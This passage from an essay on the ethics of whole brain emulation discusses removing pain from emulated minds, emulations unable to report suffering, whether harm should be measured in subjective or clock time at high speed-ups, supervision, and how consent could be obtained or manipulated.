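The simplest way to prevent physical pain would be to cut off signals from the body, and congenital insensitivity to pain gives some idea of the harm this could do. The people Cox's team studied had bitten their tongues and broken bones without noticing. One boy, who stuck knives through his arms as a street performer, died in his early teens after jumping off a roof. An emulation with a replaceable body, or none, wouldn't need pain as a warning. People with this form of insensitivity have normal intelligence, so learning doesn't seem to require physical pain. But even a very specific change can have unexpected effects. These people also can't smell, because smell neurons use the same ion channel as pain neurons.

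Pain that starts in the brain itself would need a different treatment, such as reducing the unpleasantness directly, but this could affect motivation. In 1999, Ronald Cohen and colleagues reported that patients became less likely to start things on their own after surgeons destroyed part of the anterior cingulate to relieve chronic pain. An emulated scholar with the same change might be comfortable but do very little work.

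Removing every bad feeling would be riskier still. Someone who never minded being wrong might not bother to check a proof. But bad feelings may not have to be as bad as they are. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that an animal can lose all its future offspring within moments in a fire, while no single meal can gain it nearly as many. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense, second for second, than the best pleasures. An emulation would inherit those pains even though it would not face the dangers that made them useful.

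They also cite the philosopher David Pearce, who thinks minds could be motivated by differences between good feelings. Suppose a scholar expects three research plans to feel like −5, 0 and +5. Adding 10 to each gives 5, 10 and 15, so the scholar still prefers the third plan by the same margin, but none of the plans feels bad. A human brain may not allow this change. It gets used to pleasures, so a 5 might soon feel disappointing, and it handles rewards and punishments through partly separate systems.

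Physical pain is therefore the safest thing to remove, at least from a mind that doesn't have to protect a body. Nobody knows how to also remove distress while leaving a person's curiosity, judgement and character intact.

### Emulations that can't complain

The first attempts at human emulation will probably contain serious errors. In *Being No One*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger compared the first conscious machines to infants with severe mental disabilities. He argued that they would consciously experience their own defects and have "no representatives in any ethics committee" (quoted in Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*). Metzinger later called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks doing so. *The problem of artificial suffering*, which summarizes his argument, notes that it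 also applies to whole brain emulation.

A faulty emulation might be unable to tell anyone that it was suffering. If the builders reproduced the emotional regions correctly but not the speech areas, it could be terrified and produce only noise, which the builders might take as proof that it wasn't conscious. In the MacSurfer article, Sandberg sees a similar problem with a simulated brain that has something like an epileptic seizure. He says such a brain probably isn't conscious, but the model is then close enough to a real brain to be worrying.

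Builders could watch every simulated neuron for signs of pain, so they wouldn't have to rely on what the emulation said. In 2013, Tor Wager and colleagues found a pattern in brain scans that distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth in healthy volunteers more than 90% of the time. Such a pattern can't show that an emulation is conscious, but if we assume it is, the pattern would be good evidence that it was in pain. Software could pause the run as soon as the pattern appeared. The method would be least reliable for badly damaged emulations, which would need it most, because their pain might produce a different pattern.

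Deleting a faulty emulation, or restoring it from an earlier state, wouldn't undo any pain it had felt, even though the restored mind wouldn't remember it.

Metzinger's worry is a strong reason to start with small animals, test parts of a brain separately and keep the first runs short. It is a weaker reason for a complete ban, because emulated animals might eventually replace many living ones in painful experiments. The first runs would also have to be short in the emulation's subjective time, since a ten-minute test at a speed-up of 1,000 would last almost a week for the emulated mind.

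### Does an hour count as 42 days?

At that speed, one outside hour contains 1,000 subjective hours, or about 42 days. If the emulated person has a headache throughout, we could count the harm as an hour of headache or as 42 days of it. The table shows the harm under each method for a headache that lasts one subjective day, relative to the same headache in a living person.

| Speed-up | Outside time | Harm counted by the clock | Harm counted in subjective time |
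|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 days | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 day | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 0.001 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09 seconds | 0.000001 | 1 |

Shulman and Bostrom think that if a digital mind fits thousands of subjective years into a calendar year, the subjective years are the right measure of how much it gains from living longer. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, take the same view of experiences in general.

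The best argument for this view uses one life run at several speeds. Mogensen sets it out in *Welfare and Felt Duration* before rejecting it. Probes record every detail of a woman named Simone's neural activity throughout her life. A computer then simulates her whole life, once in under an hour and once over several decades. Both runs perform the same computations, so the simulated women have the same thoughts and the same pains, and neither can tell how fast she is running. It seems strange to think that one suffers far more than the other.

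Measuring pain by clock time also has consequences that are hard to accept. A torturer could make a subjective year of torture almost harmless by running it in 32 seconds. The first human emulations may run slower than biological brains, in which case they would suffer more than we do from the same injuries. At the speed of the K computer's cerebellum model, a subjective minute of pain would count as nearly ten hours.

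The same problem arises with copies. Running 1,000 copies at ordinary speed for an hour takes about as much computing as running one emulation 1,000 times faster for an hour. If they are all in pain, then measured by the clock, the copies have 1,000 hours of pain in total and the faster emulation has one, for the same amount of brain activity.

Mogensen replies that supporters of subjective time haven't explained why it matters. A longer felt duration must be a difference in the experience itself, not just in beliefs about how long it lasted, since someone in pain for six minutes is no better off for thinking it was five. He examines two theories of what that difference could be.

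On one theory, time seems slow when our thoughts speed up relative to events around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said a few seconds felt like five minutes. But Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse just because the person is thinking faster while feeling it.

On the other theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer if it fills more frames. Mogensen asks why the number of frames should matter, since a mind with continuous experience could suffer without having any. He can make sense of it only if we are briefly unconscious between frames. If each moment of pain lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, packing the frames together could make the pain worse by a factor of at most

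1 + y/x

If the gaps were as long as the frames, the pain could at most double. For it to become 1,000 times worse, people would have to be unconscious for 99.9% of their waking lives. Even then, the pain would be worse only because it filled more clock time.

Mogensen also denies that two experiences must be equally bad if the person can't tell them apart. Two minds with almost no memory could feel the same constant pain, one for one second and the other for two. Each moment t of the shorter pain would match moment 2t of the longer one and feel identical to it, yet the longer pain seems worse.

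This example shows that being unable to tell two pains apart isn't enough to make them equally bad, but it doesn't settle Simone's case. An ordinary brain would go through twice as much activity in two seconds as in one, while all of Simone's runs contain the same activity. So someone can agree that the two-second pain is worse and still measure pain by the amount of brain activity. Mogensen would ask why activity should matter more than time. He argues that real experiences take place in time, which models of computation leave out.

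A commenter on Mogensen's *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* suggests that measuring pain in subjective time and in objective time may sometimes give the same result. Slowing a processor's clock only lengthens the pauses between its steps. If the emulation feels nothing during those pauses, the slow run contains no more pain than the fast one, even when measured in objective time. But engineers can also speed up an emulation by adding processors, and this argument doesn't clearly cover that case.

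Subjective time looks like the better measure for an emulation, mainly because the alternative makes suffering depend so heavily on a setting that the sufferer can't detect. Mogensen is right that nobody has a full explanation of why. But even someone who gave subjective time only a 20% chance of being the right measure would have reason to be careful. The average weight of an outside hour of pain at a speed-up of 1,000 would be

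0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1 = 200.8 hours

Philosophers disagree about whether we should average over moral views in this way. If we do, a small chance of a thousandfold harm outweighs almost everything else.

### Leaving it alone to study

If subjective time counts, no human supervisor could react quickly enough to protect an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed. Even if someone noticed a problem and stopped the run within 30 seconds, the emulated person would have been in distress for more than eight subjective hours. If the supervisor left for an hour, the emulated person would be unsupervised for about six subjective weeks.

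The emulated person would therefore need direct control over pain relief, running speed and pausing. Automatic monitoring would have to cover times when the person was too ill or confused to use these controls. A weekly check-up would come due every ten minutes of outside time, so another emulation running at the same speed would probably have to do it. Pausing would be an advantage over ordinary medicine, because the person would feel nothing while doctors spent a month working out what was wrong.

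Owners might not want to provide any of this, because they would lose working time with each pause. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that the vulnerability of conscious emulations depends more on how we design institutions than on individual ethics. That seems right for a mind whose owner controls its surroundings, its speed and whether it can contact anyone else.

### Could it agree in advance?

The person could agree to the run before the scan, but that would do little to settle whether the run was ethical. Nobody has lived for 1,000 years, so nobody could tell them what they were agreeing to. The standard rules for medical research also let volunteers withdraw at any time, because people can't always predict how an experiment will feel. After a few centuries, the emulation might have so few memories or intentions in common with the person who signed that the agreement would be closer to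 one person volunteering another.

The emulation could give its own consent when it woke up, and it would remember having agreed. But its owners could manipulate the answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it will say yes to any one way of putting the question. If the owners restarted it from the same saved state and tried 50 different ways, the chance of at least one yes would be

1 − 0.9^50 = 99.5%

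They could then keep the copy that agreed and delete the others. If they edited the mind so that it never wanted to leave, its agreement would be worthless too.

Advance consent could reasonably cover starting the run, but not finishing it. The emulation would have to be able to renew or withdraw its consent often, perhaps every subjective month, which at a speed-up of 1,000 means every 44 minutes. Someone independent of the owners would have to record every refusal, so that nobody could erase one by restoring the emulation to an earlier state. The emulation would also need an acceptable alternative to continuing, because its consent to another century of study would mean very little if refusing meant deletion.
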